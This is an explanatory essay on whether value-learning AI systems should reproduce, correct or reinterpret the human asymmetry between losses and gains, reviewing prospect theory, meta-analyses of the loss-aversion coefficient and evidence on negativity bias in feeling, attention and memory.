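# Should AI systems that learn human values inherit the human asymmetry between bad and good?

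## What it means for bad to outweigh good

People tend to give a bad thing more weight than a good thing of the same size. They turn down bets that would make them money on average, and insults stay with them longer than compliments. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns its goals from people, its evidence will contain this asymmetry throughout. Its developers have to decide whether the system should copy the asymmetry, remove it, or keep it on the ground that bad things really do matter more.

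Suppose a woman lets a program manage her savings. The program has records of her several times refusing an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, a bet that would gain her $25 on average. Now a similar bet comes up, and the program has to decide for her. Whether it should refuse depends on why she did, and the records are consistent with several reasons. Perhaps a loss hurts her more than a gain of the same size pleases her. Perhaps the $100 was rent money, so losing it would have done her more harm than the amount suggests. Or she may have refused by reflex, and would reject that reflex if someone showed her the arithmetic.

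The puzzle is harder with a patient who has turned down treatments with good odds than with savings, because nobody can average pain against months of life like dollars. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Prospect Theory*, sensibly advises finding out how much discomfort the patient would accept to live a bit longer, and distrusting any program that tells people what to do without asking what they want. Past refusals are a poor substitute for asking, but they are often the evidence a program has.

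### Five claims behind one slogan

Psychologists sum up the asymmetry as "bad is stronger than good", after a much-cited review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues. Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, went through that review and found "strength" standing for more than a dozen different measurements, some of them opposed. When people took longer over bad information, the reviewers counted it as strength, and when people took less time over it they counted that too. Someone who repeats the slogan may mean any of five things:

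- Bad events happen more often than good ones. This is probably false for most people. Rozin and Royzman, in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, take bad events to be much the rarer kind, and Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, use that rarity to explain why bad things usually teach the stronger lesson. Conditioning experiments typically show people good and bad items equally often, and in the pooled data from those experiments they found no extra learning from the bad.
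- The worst experiences are more intense than the best. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, accepts this for evolved animals and passes on an explanation from Carl Shulman: an animal can lose all its future offspring in one event, while the best single event wins it only some chance of starting one pregnancy.
- A bad event affects the mind more than an equally large good one. This is negativity bias in the strict sense.
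- People give a loss more weight in a choice than a gain of the same size. Economists call this loss aversion.
- Bad things matter more. On the welfare version, which *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* defends, a pain makes a life worse by more than an equal quantity of pleasure makes it better. On the moral version, preventing suffering has priority over creating as much happiness. Philosophers argue for and against both on grounds that owe little to experiments on choice.

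Baumeister distinguishes how common bad things are from how powerful they are, as in the title of his interview with Farsides (2020), *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*.

A made-up case shows how loosely the five are connected. Suppose an instrument could record how good or bad each of Mira's days feels, with zero for neutral. If it reads −1 on twenty days and +1 on ten, her bad days are more frequent, but nothing else on the list has to be true of her. If it reads +1 on twenty-nine days and −9 on the day she passes a kidney stone, bad days are rare but far more intense than her best days. If she has one day at +3 and one at −3, and thinks about the bad one for a week but forgets the good one by evening, the bad day has the larger effect on her mind (and if the brooding itself hurts, the instrument will record that on the later days). Now suppose she forgets both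 equally fast, and winning $100 raises the reading exactly as much as losing $100 lowers it. If she still refuses the $150 bet, she is loss averse without any matching asymmetry in her feelings. Finally, even if every reading and every choice were symmetrical, a day at −3 could still take more from her life than a day at +3 adds. No instrument would show this, because it is a claim about value.

The savings program should account for how often bad outcomes occur in its probabilities, and for how intense they are in the size it assigns to each outcome. Neither fact calls for an extra weight on bad outcomes. A medical program that scores the kidney stone at −9 and then doubles the score because bad is stronger than good has counted one fact twice, and it will advise against treatments that a well-informed patient would take.

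### A zero point and a common scale

Even counting bad events requires a dividing line between bad and good. The other claims compare sizes, so they also need a unit for measuring distance from that line in both directions.

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, called the line between pleasure and pain the "hedonistic zero", a perfectly neutral feeling that people must at least pass through on the way from one to the other. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* gives an example in which the first four slices of bread are pleasant, the fifth and sixth are neutral, and any past the seventh are painful. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, compare the scale with felt temperature. A person who puts one hand in warm water and the other in somewhat warmer water will in time report that both hands feel the same, neither hot nor cold. What produces the neutral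 feeling depends on the setting, but the feeling itself stays the same, so it can serve as a natural zero.

Without a neutral point, we can't distinguish the absence of a good from the presence of a bad. In *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*, Woodard imagines Ash, who loves chocolate and one day cannot taste it. His day is worse than it would have been with the pleasure, but the missing pleasure doesn't add anything bad to it. Woodard therefore compares each feature of a life with a neutral feature, one that in itself makes no difference to how well the life goes.

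Tomasik considers a simple learning agent whose rewards run from 0 to 1. If the neutral point between pain and pleasure is set at 0.5, a reward of 0.3 is a pain exactly as large as the pleasure of 0.7. If it is set at 1, nearly everything that happens to the agent is suffering. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour which neutral point is right, because subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the ranking of equally long courses of action.

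Researchers also use different zeros for different purposes. In studies of choice, the zero is the reference point from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss, often what she has now. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of Anthony, who owns $1 million, and Betty, who owns $4 million. An outcome that leaves each of them with $2 million is a gain for Anthony and a loss for Betty. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies self-reported wellbeing, uses a different neutral point, the level at which existing and not existing are equally good for someone. A woman who expected a raise of $5,000 and gets $2,000 has suffered a loss relative to what she expected, but her life may still be far above that neutral point. A program that treats her disappointment as evidence of a bad life confuses the two zeros.

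"Equal size" has at least three meanings. The easiest is an equal amount of money, and Rozin and Royzman note that tests of whether a bad event is more potent than its good counterpart usually rely on it. But equal sums need not matter equally to the person, as the rent money example shows. Even when a loss and a gain are matched by their effect on the person, another asymmetry can remain. Suppose that losing $100 is as bad as winning $150 is good. The two together should then cancel out. If people still dislike the pair, the combination is worse than the sum of its parts, which Rozin and Royzman call negativity dominance.

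Felt intensity comes closer to what most people mean. Some psychologists hold that people can match intensities across the senses, for example the loudness of a sound to the sweetness of a taste, and perhaps they can also match a pleasure to a pain. Woodard tried this with half an hour in a warm bath and half an hour of being cold, but could not say with confidence whether the two together would leave a life better or worse. He suspected that his estimate of the amount of pleasure already reflected his view of its value. Knutsson (2016) turns this suspicion into an objection. He sympathises with a critic, described by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who takes "this pain is more intense than that pleasure" to mean just that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. If the critic is right, nobody can first match a pain and a pleasure for intensity and then ask which counts for more. The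 objection seems too strong for one person's mild and brief experiences, which people roughly match in ordinary life. It is much harder to answer when the comparison is between torture and bliss, or between one person's pain and another's pleasure.

The third meaning concerns duration, which has the advantage of being measurable in minutes. Sidgwick had already argued that a weaker pleasure equals a stronger one if it lasts long enough. Under the rule that Kahneman and colleagues work out, an episode with sixty minutes of pleasure and ten of pain is good on the whole only if the pain is on average less than six times as intense as the pleasure. This calculation makes sense only if the intensities of pleasure and pain are measured on ratio scales (scales like length, where "twice as much" means something) with the same zero.

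### The value function

For choices about money there is a standard formula. It comes from prospect theory, a description of how people choose under risk, in the version of Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α, if x is less than zero

Here x is the change from the reference point, in dollars, and v(x) is the value a person places on that change, judging by their choices. The exponent α sets how quickly the effect of each further dollar shrinks. When α is below 1, a second $100 gained or lost matters less than the first. The loss-aversion coefficient λ (lambda) is the weight on a loss divided by the weight on an equal gain, so λ = 1 means the two count the same.

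Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula separately to each of 25 graduate students. They allowed gains and losses different exponents, but the median was 0.88 for both, and the median λ was 2.25. Because the exponents match, λ alone can summarize the asymmetry. With unequal exponents, the ratio of a loss's weight to that of an equal gain would change with the size of the stake, and even with the currency.

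With these values, a gain of $100 scores about 57.5 and a loss of $100 about −129.5. A gain of $150 scores about 82, too little to make up for the loss, so the formula reproduces the woman's refusals. It predicts a break-even gain of about $251, or about $274 if we include the full theory's distortion of probabilities. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked the students directly what gain would make an even chance of losing $100 acceptable, the median answer was $202. Medians fitted to many choices need not reproduce the answer to any one of them, which is a reason to treat λ as a summary of behaviour rather than a constant of the mind. Researchers also dispute its size. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) lists later meta-analyses with estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07.

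A refusal can also have nothing to do with λ. If the woman is offered $100 for certain or an even chance of $210, the formula predicts that she will take the $100, even though the gamble is worth $105 on average. This is only because α is below 1, since neither option involves a loss. But if she already thinks of the $100 as hers, she sees the gamble as an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and λ affects her choice too. The program records the same choice in both cases.

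### Choosing and feeling

Prospect theory is a theory of decision utility, the value of an outcome as shown by a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of a patient who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and is equally willing to use either toaster. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility for him but different experienced utility.

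People with good memories do something similar. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues recount, 32 volunteers held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 per cent chose the longer one. It included all the pain of the short trial plus the extra discomfort, but it ended more mildly, and people seem to judge such episodes by their worst moment and their end. A program that assumed the volunteers had chosen what was best for them would give most of them an extra half minute of discomfort. The same caution applies to λ, because a coefficient of 2.25 measures how people choose. When losses arrive, they might feel 2.25 times as strong as gains, or no stronger at all.

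### Value learning and three policies

Value learning means getting an AI system's goals from evidence about what people want, instead of writing them by hand. The evidence may be choices, ratings of the system's answers, or text. Designers always need an assumption as well about how people's values lead to their behavior, because the same refusal can mean different things depending on whether the person weighs gains and losses equally or gives losses more weight. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a model of how one learns the values of others, includes one term for how far an option's payoff exceeds the alternative's and another, with its own weight, for how far it falls short. With enough varied choices, a model of this kind can estimate how strongly someone avoids losses. What to do with the estimate is a separate decision, and designers have three policies to choose from.

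They can reproduce the asymmetry, so that the program chooses as the woman would, with the same λ. This may also happen if nobody decides. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, research summaries that described loss aversion as a bias. The models' own answers about bets were still loss averse, and more so when the summary reported a larger effect. Both models are now old, and the test used prompts rather than training, but it suggests that calling something a bias is not enough to keep a system from copying it.

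They can correct the asymmetry by treating the extra weight on losses as an error, setting λ to 1 and choosing what the woman would choose without that extra weight. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* leans toward this approach. It accepts that prospect theory predicts people's behavior better than standard utility theory does, but denies that this makes it the best guide for an artificial agent, and it bases its own agents on utility theory. A corrected system would still count the real consequences of a loss in full, including an eviction if the $100 is the rent.

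Or they can treat the asymmetry as a claim about welfare and give bad outcomes extra weight because bad things matter more, whatever the person's choices look like. They then have to derive the weight from an argument about value, because they can't get it from an estimate of λ.

A program that reproduces will refuse the $150 bet, and a program that corrects will accept it. A program that weights as welfare will probably accept it too, since losing $100 that she can spare involves hardly any suffering. Suppose instead that a patient whose past choices show no loss aversion is offered a drug with even odds of a very good month or an equally intense bad one. Reproducing and correcting both rate taking the drug and declining it equally, while weighting as welfare counts against taking it.

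## Do losses weigh more than gains in people's choices?

Losses usually weigh more than gains when the sums are large, but often don't in bets of a few dollars. Researchers who pool the published experiments get averages for the loss-aversion coefficient λ from just above 1 to about 2. A program that predicts or imitates someone's choices needs a value for λ, and different values within that range can lead to opposite decisions.

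Take an even chance of winning £150 or losing £100. Set α to 1, so that every pound counts as much as the one before it, and ignore any distortion of the probabilities. The bet then scores

½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ

and the person accepts when λ is below 1.5. At λ = 1.96 the score is 75 − 98 = −23, and she refuses. At λ = 1.07 it is 75 − 53.5 = +21.5, and she plays. Both values are averages from recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies.

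### Measuring λ with mixed bets

Measuring λ requires a bet that could end in either a gain or a loss. If every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies all of them and cancels out. For a bet with a 50% chance of a gain and a 50% chance of a loss, and with α = 1, λ equals the gain divided by the loss when the person is indifferent between playing and not playing. Someone who will just barely risk £100 to win £150 on a coin flip has a λ of 1.5.

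A popular way to find that point is to fix the gain and vary the loss. In experiments described in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2022), Mrkva and colleagues (2020) offered people a coin toss with a prize of €6 and a loss that rose from €2 to €7. They calculated λ by dividing the prize by the smallest loss the person turned down. Someone who accepts a loss of €3 but not €4 gets a λ of 6/4 = 1.5, though their answers fit any value from 1.5 to 2.

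Other researchers vary both the gain and the loss. In *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* (2026), participants accepted or rejected 144 bets, and the researchers estimated how much each extra dollar of gain or loss changed the chance of acceptance. The ratio of the two effects is λ. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) used a computer to choose 20 questions for each person based on her earlier answers. Some of the bets had only gains and some only losses, so the researchers could estimate the curvature of the value function separately from λ.

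### Three averages

The largest synthesis, *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024), combined 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient from 150 articles. The estimated mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), included any empirical study that estimated the coefficient, among them work on stock prices, transport and television game shows.

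Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, were much more selective. They included only published experiments with mixed bets for which they could get the original data, which left 17 articles and 19 estimates. They fitted one model to all the data instead of averaging the published coefficients, and their mean loss-aversion coefficient was 1.31. Only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

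The lowest average, 1.07, comes from Yechiam and Zeif (2025), in *Loss aversion is not robust*. They reanalyzed the data of Brown and colleagues and found very little loss aversion, on average, when the gains and losses on offer were equal in size and came in no particular order.

So 1.955 is the best summary of what researchers have reported, but it describes people only if the usual experiments are sound. Someone reading recent work could easily miss this dispute. For example, *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* (2026) still gives λ as around 2 and cites the contrary evidence in a "but see also".

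Some of the gap comes from averaging ratios. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains and another does the reverse, their coefficients are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 even though the two biases are equal and opposite. A few very loss-averse people can also raise a mean a lot. In 85 cases where researchers reported both a mean and a median for the same participants, Brown and colleagues found that the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Their model gives imprecise estimates less weight, which removes some of this inflation.

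Publication bias may account for more. When Brown and colleagues plotted the estimates against their precision, 95 per cent lay at or above 1, and the most precise ones clustered between 1 and 2. Researchers could produce a lopsided plot like this by leaving low estimates unpublished. But real loss aversion would also put most estimates above 1, and a ratio that can't fall below zero can be too high by more than it can be too low. An older meta-analysis of how consumers choose brands, by Neumann and Böckenholt (2014), offers more direct evidence of publication bias, because its unpublished studies gave lower values than its published ones.

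The narrow interval around 1.955 reflects only uncertainty about the average of the whole literature. Estimates from individual papers vary far more, with a standard deviation of about 0.74 in the working paper. Under the skewed distribution that Brown and colleagues fitted, about 95 per cent of papers would have averages between roughly 0.9 and 3.8. They found few features of study design that went with substantially higher or lower estimates, but their critics think the list of bets is the important feature.

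### How the list of bets affects the answer

Lists of bets often offer gains larger than the losses, and this alone can produce a λ above 1. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of a list with a prize of $100 and losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. A person who rejects all four bets gets a λ of 10 and a person who accepts them all gets 0, so people who answer at random will average about 3.5.

The 2026 study with 144 bets has a subtler form of the problem. Its gains ran from 200 to 640 Taiwan dollars and its losses from 100 to 320, exactly half as much. A participant might ignore the sums themselves and accept a bet whenever the gain is higher in its range than the loss is in its own. A gain of 420 is in the middle of its range, and so is a loss of 210, so she would accept whenever the gain is more than twice the loss. The regression would then put her λ at about 2, the textbook value, even though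 she never compared the two amounts directly.

Real people behave somewhat like her. *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (Walasek and Stewart, 2015) reports four experiments that changed only the ranges of gains and losses. Participants were loss averse when they saw a wide range of gains and a narrow range of losses. When the ranges were swapped, λ dropped below 1, and when they were equal, loss aversion was very weak. *Losing my loss aversion* (Rakow, Cheung and Restelli, 2020) reports median λs of 1.34 and 1.54 in two groups who saw high gains and low losses, and 0.77 and 0.94 in two groups who saw the opposite. Each group had only 31 to 36 people, but the direction is consistent.

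Walasek and Stewart had predicted this from a theory called decision by sampling. On this theory, people judge a loss by ranking it against other losses they remember, and a gain by ranking it against other gains. Losing $20 seems large to someone who has just seen a run of $5 losses. A reviewer suggested another explanation, that participants like to accept about half of whatever bets they see. Under either explanation, the coefficient depends partly on the list of bets, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it elsewhere.

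The order of the bets also affects measured loss aversion. Using the original list from Mrkva and colleagues, Zeif and Yechiam found a mean λ of 1.59 when the losses rose steadily and 1.32 when the same bets came in random order. They suspect that some people treat a rising list as a multiple-choice test and pick the best bargain.

### The dispute over small stakes

Much of the case for loss aversion rests on small bets. A woman who cares about her total wealth has good reason to refuse a bet that could make her lose her house, but winning or losing a few dollars hardly changes her wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin and others showed that if diminishing returns to wealth made people refuse small bets, the same people would have to be absurdly cautious about large ones. Giving losses extra weight explains why people would refuse small bets without implying such caution about large ones, but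 this supports loss aversion only if people do refuse small bets.

Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, collected evidence that losses often don't weigh more than gains. In a passage quoted in *The death of behavioral economics*, they cite investment experiments in which people chose a riskier option over a safer one with a higher expected value. Mrkva and colleagues replied with a very large sample. In every one of their studies of risky lotteries and investments, they found a mean λ (the weight of losses relative to gains) above 1, even for losses as small as €2. In most of these studies, the mean was above 2.25.

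Zeif and Yechiam then reran those tasks. With the original lists, only 23 per cent of 400 online participants took an even chance of winning or losing $6, much as Mrkva and colleagues would expect. In five further studies with 2,001 participants, they centred the losses on the size of the gain and shuffled the order. The results for bets with equal gains and losses include these:

| Amount won or lost | Share who took the bet | Mean λ |
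|---|---|---|
| $6, hypothetical | 50.7% | 0.92 |
| $6, real payment | 68.5% | 0.64 |
| $10, hypothetical | 63.8% | – |
| $20, hypothetical | 49.8% | about 1 |
| $40, hypothetical | 34.5% | 1.16 |
| $100, hypothetical | 33.5% | 1.64 |

The values in the λ column are probably a little low. A participant who accepts a loss of $5 but refuses $6 gets a coefficient of exactly 1, though her true value could be as high as 1.2. The share of participants who took the bet doesn't have this flaw, and it shows the same change, with the drop between $20 and $40. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. That seems fair, because the original result was replicated under the original procedure but disappeared when the procedure changed.

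Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, objected to the test because, in the 1992 version of prospect theory, people may distort the probability of a gain differently from the probability of a loss. Someone who gives the chance of winning an even bet a weight of 0.5 and the chance of losing it a weight of 0.4 will be indifferent to the bet when the stakes are equal, even though her loss aversion coefficient, λ, is 1.25.

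Their own procedure avoids this problem. They find the loss L that exactly offsets a gain G in an even bet. Then they find the sure gain that the person values as much as an even chance of G, and the sure loss that she minds as much as an even chance of L. Each sure amount matters as much to her as its half of the original bet, probability weight included, so the two sure amounts also offset each other. If the sure gain is €4 and the sure loss is €3, losing €3 weighs as much as gaining €4, and λ is about 1.33.

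Bleichrodt and L'Haridon asked 266 students in Rotterdam hypothetical questions and found loss aversion coefficients between 1.25 and 1.45, whether the prize that anchored the questions was €10 or €2,000. The objection about probability weights is correct in principle, but they note that the two weights are usually close on average. The objection is therefore a better explanation of why one person's answer to an equal bet may mislead than of why half of a large group takes the bet. Some of the disagreement may instead come from who took part, since students are unusually loss averse.

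### Inertia and attention

Refusing a bet also means leaving things as they are. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), David Gal ran a version of a classic experiment with mugs in 2003 and got the typical result. Owners ask more for a mug than buyers will pay, a pattern called the endowment effect and usually explained by loss aversion. Gal's 2006 paper, *A psychological law of inertia and the illusion of loss aversion*, argued that these choices are always between the status quo and a change. In his view, people act when they have a motive to, and their preferences are often too fuzzy to supply one, so they keep the mug or decline the bet without giving losses any special weight.

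If Gal is right, the wording of the offer should matter. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) compares two studies of an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. In one, 45 per cent of participants said they would play, while in the other, 78 per cent chose the bet over $0 for certain. With α = 1, refusing this bet implies a λ above 4, which is hard to believe of more than half the population. However, the two studies had different participants, and Zeif and Yechiam found a smaller effect when they compared the wordings directly with $6 bets. The mean λ was 1.00 with "accept or reject" and 0.84 with a choice between two options.

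Inertia can't be the whole explanation, because the $100 bets in the table used the choice wording and two-thirds of participants still turned down the even one. The endowment effect, however, seems largely separate from loss aversion. In one study by Zeif and Yechiam, people asked 1.73 times as much to sell a lottery ticket as they would pay for it, but showed no loss aversion in $6 bets. The correlation between the two was 0.17, whereas Mrkva and colleagues had reported 0.55. A program that infers λ from how reluctant its user is to part with her possessions will get a poor estimate.

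Yechiam has also proposed that losses attract attention without getting extra weight. In this theory, which he calls loss attention, someone may think harder about the £100 she could lose and still take the bet as readily as if gains and losses counted the same. The theory predicts that people put in more effort when they have something to lose. In *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, Zeif and Yechiam (2025) reasoned that the same motivation might make people cheat more to avoid a penalty than to earn an equal bonus, especially on tasks that reward effort. In seven studies with 3,803 online workers, people cheated about equally under both framings, with a standardized difference of 0.004. This is some evidence against both loss attention and loss aversion, but losses might still affect attention in other settings.

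### Who is choosing, and about what

Most of these experiments tested students or people who take online surveys for money. Chapman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of the US population, 3,000 people in all, with real payments. In the main sample, 60 per cent accepted an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses $1 on average, compared with 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh. A panel of 87 experts had predicted the student figure almost exactly, but guessed 30 per cent for the general population.

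Across the three surveys, between 47 and 57 per cent of people had a λ below 1, which Chapman and colleagues call loss tolerance. A general taste for gambling does not explain this, since only 39 per cent of the main sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90. Loss aversion was more common among people who did well on tests of reasoning, and young adults with degrees gave results similar to the students'.

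One possible flaw is that the participants could lose only points that the researchers had just given them. People may be careless with such windfalls, and Zeif and Yechiam acknowledge the same weakness in their work on cheating, where 80 per cent took an even bet on their small bonus. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which participants considered that they could not lose their own money, and it fitted the choices very badly. Their stakes were small, though, so the finding is weak evidence about bets that could cost someone a month's rent.

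Age may matter too, but the findings conflict. Mrkva and colleagues found that older people were more loss averse, while Zeif and Yechiam mostly found no relation. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025), in *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion*, pooled five datasets with 1,120 people and found that loss aversion followed a shallow U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at about age 51.

Loss aversion varies just as much in decisions about things other than small cash bets. For health outcomes, *Ambiguity preferences for health* gives median ratios between 1.45 and 1.92 when people knew the odds. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* found a weak tendency to avoid losses but no loss aversion in three experiments where groups played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* reports strong to extreme loss aversion among decision-makers in an industry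 where a loss can threaten a business's survival. It is still unclear whether loss aversion differs when people learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Busch and Pachur (2024), in *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, found no credible difference, but few studies of the question have used mixed bets.

### Choosing a λ for one person

A designer who builds a single λ into a system assumes that people treat a bet the same way at every scale. Changing α doesn't help as long as gains and losses share the same exponent, because multiplying both amounts in an even bet by ten then multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. But the participants in the table accepted small bets and refused large ones with the same odds. A system with λ fixed at 1.96 will predict that people refuse an even chance of winning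 £9 or losing £6, since 4.5 − 5.88 is negative. With the 0.92 that Zeif and Yechiam found for bets of about that size, the score is 4.5 − 2.76 = +1.74, and most people should accept. The system would therefore systematically predict too many refusals when little is at stake.

The most useful evidence for the £150 bet is how people chose when they faced a similar one. Zeif and Yechiam offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing $70, which has nearly the same ratio of gain to loss, and 45 per cent took it. A program that knows nothing else about its user should therefore put the chance that she accepts at about one half and, if the decision matters, ask her. If it relied on either 1.96 or 1.07, it would confidently predict her choice even though people split almost evenly.

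If the program has records of her choices, it can estimate her own λ, as long as it also records what she was offered. If the possible gains in those offers are always about twice the losses, the estimate can come out at 2 for the reason given above. The designer can check by offering her bets with the ranges reversed. If the estimate falls from 1.5 to 0.8, as the medians did between the groups in *Losing my loss aversion*, it mostly reflects the offers. Even a good estimate will go out of date. When Chapman and colleagues measured the same people about six months apart, the two sets of coefficients had a correlation of 0.38, similar to what they found for risk aversion.

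The designer should also allow for values of λ well below 1. In the main sample of Chapman and colleagues, a third of people had a λ under 0.57. Someone with a λ of 0.57 will accept an even chance of winning £60 or losing £100, because half of £60 is £30, while half of £100, multiplied by 0.57, is only £28.50. She will lose an average of £20 each time she takes the bet. Loss-tolerant people in the survey gambled more, had fewer financial assets, and were more likely to have had a recent financial shock. A program that copied their weights would keep taking bets that lose money on average, but correcting the weights would make it more cautious than the people it serves.

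## Do bad experiences outweigh good ones in feeling, attention and memory?

Bad experiences outweigh good ones on some measures but not on others. Unpleasant words about people hold attention longer, insults predict the state of a marriage better than kindnesses do, and a bad day tends to lower the next day's mood while a good day does little to raise it. But memory mostly favours good experiences, and people who win or lose a few pounds report about equally strong feelings. The loss aversion (λ) estimated from someone's bets is therefore a poor guide to how bad her losses feel.

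Much of the case for a general negativity bias comes from two reviews published in 2001. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) gathered studies from across psychology, starting from about 100 replies to an email they had sent to a mailing list of social psychologists. They gave more weight to agreement between areas than to the strength of the evidence within each. That is a weakness, because if psychologists mostly notice and publish striking effects of bad events, the evidence in every area will be biased in the same direction. In the other review, Rozin and Royzman divided negativity bias into four components.

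### Four components and a counterweight

Negative potency is negativity bias in the strict sense: a bad event has a larger effect than an equally large good one. Rozin and Royzman cite Bloom and Price's (1975) study of American presidential elections, in which the president's party lost votes because of economic downturns but gained almost none from upturns.

Steeper negative gradients mean that as events get closer in space or time, bad ones get worse faster than good ones get better. The psychologist J. S. Brown measured how hard rats pulled toward food at the end of an alley and how hard they pulled away from a place where they had been shocked. The pull away from the shock increased more steeply as the rats got closer. This difference may be specific to food and shock, since a rat is hungry wherever it stands but mainly fears the shock when it is near. Rozin and Royzman asked people to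 rate a day on which one good and one bad event would happen. People rated the same combination more negatively when the day was tomorrow than when it was a month away.

Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad is worse than the sum of its parts, as with the $100 loss and the $150 win that should cancel out but don't. Rozin and Royzman's favourite example is a cockroach that ruins a delicious meal by touching it, while no food can make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching it. They think dominance is the most robust of the four, but they admit that examples like this are more convincing than logical, because nobody has shown that the meal is as good as the cockroach is bad. When they asked people directly for the net value of losing $100 and gaining $100, most said zero.

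Negative differentiation means that people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Baumeister and colleagues describe a list of 558 English emotion words, of which 62 per cent were negative.

John Cacioppo and his collaborators describe an opposing tendency to treat nearly neutral things as mildly good, which they call the positivity offset. Combined with a response that grows faster for bad things than for good ones, this makes the direction of the asymmetry depend on intensity. Suppose a good thing of strength s adds 1 + s to someone's evaluation and a bad thing of the same strength subtracts 2s. At a strength of 0.5, the two together come to 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. At 1 they cancel, and at 3 they come to 4 − 6 = −2. With these invented numbers, a researcher who used mild stimuli would conclude that good is stronger, and one who used intense stimuli would conclude the reverse.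 Zeif and Yechiam found a similar pattern in their bets, with losses counting for more only once the sums were fairly large.

### Attention and learning

The best evidence on attention comes from an experiment by Pratto and John (1991), which Rozin and Royzman describe. Participants had to name the ink colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. They took longer when the word named an undesirable character trait than a desirable one, which suggests that the bad words were harder to ignore. The difference remained when the researchers matched the words for how extreme and, separately, how common the traits were. Participants also remembered more of the undesirable words afterwards, though nobody had told them to learn any. The effect disappeared with words that didn't name traits, so the experiment is good evidence about attention to other people's faults but weak evidence about attention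 to bad things in general.

Learning is harder to study, because no one knows how many food pellets are as good as one electric shock is bad. Costantini and Hoving (1973) avoided this problem by letting one group of children win the same number of marbles that another group could lose. The first group started with an empty container and was told to win as many marbles as possible. The second started with a full container and was told to lose as few as possible. The children had to walk along a board as slowly as they could, and to wait as long as they could before reporting that they had found two matching animals. Those who stood to lose marbles held back longer on both tasks.

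A threat of loss may particularly encourage holding back, so the result might not extend to tasks that call for action. Baumeister and colleagues cite several older studies of such tasks, in which children learned faster from a loud tone or the word "Wrong" than from candy or the word "Correct". But those studies also have the matching problem. In another study, of 540 schoolchildren, a loud noise after mistakes worked better than a token after correct answers, yet children who got both did no better than children who got only tokens. If punishment had the stronger effect, adding it to the tokens should have helped.

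Baeyens and colleagues (1990) paired neutral flavours with either a nasty-tasting substance or sugar. After about 12 pairings, people disliked the flavours paired with the nasty taste, and they still did a week later, while sugar produced no liking. But Corns points out that participants had rated the sugary taste as unpleasant, which Baumeister and colleagues missed, so the experiment compared two bad tastes. Sperlich and Unkelbach's pooled data, which showed no more learning from bad items than from good ones, are a better guide to this kind of conditioning. Nausea is a special case, since one bout can put a person off a food for years and nobody has documented a liking that forms as fast.

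### Impressions of people

One theft usually damages a person's reputation more than one honest act improves it. In judgments of ability, however, good performance counts for more than bad. In work by Skowronski and Carlston (1992), reported by Rozin and Royzman, someone who behaved very intelligently once and stupidly three times still seemed intelligent.

Skowronski and Carlston explain both results by how much an act reveals about a person. Dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, so an honest act is weak evidence of honesty, while a theft is strong evidence of dishonesty. Clever people often do silly things but dull people rarely do brilliant ones, so a brilliant act is stronger evidence of ability than a silly act is of its absence. Suppose, for example, that an honest person steals at 1 per cent of opportunities and a thief at 30 per cent. Seeing one theft should multiply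 an observer's odds that the person is a thief by 30, and seeing the person pass up one opportunity should multiply them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. Even an unbiased observer would therefore need to see about ten honest acts to offset one theft.

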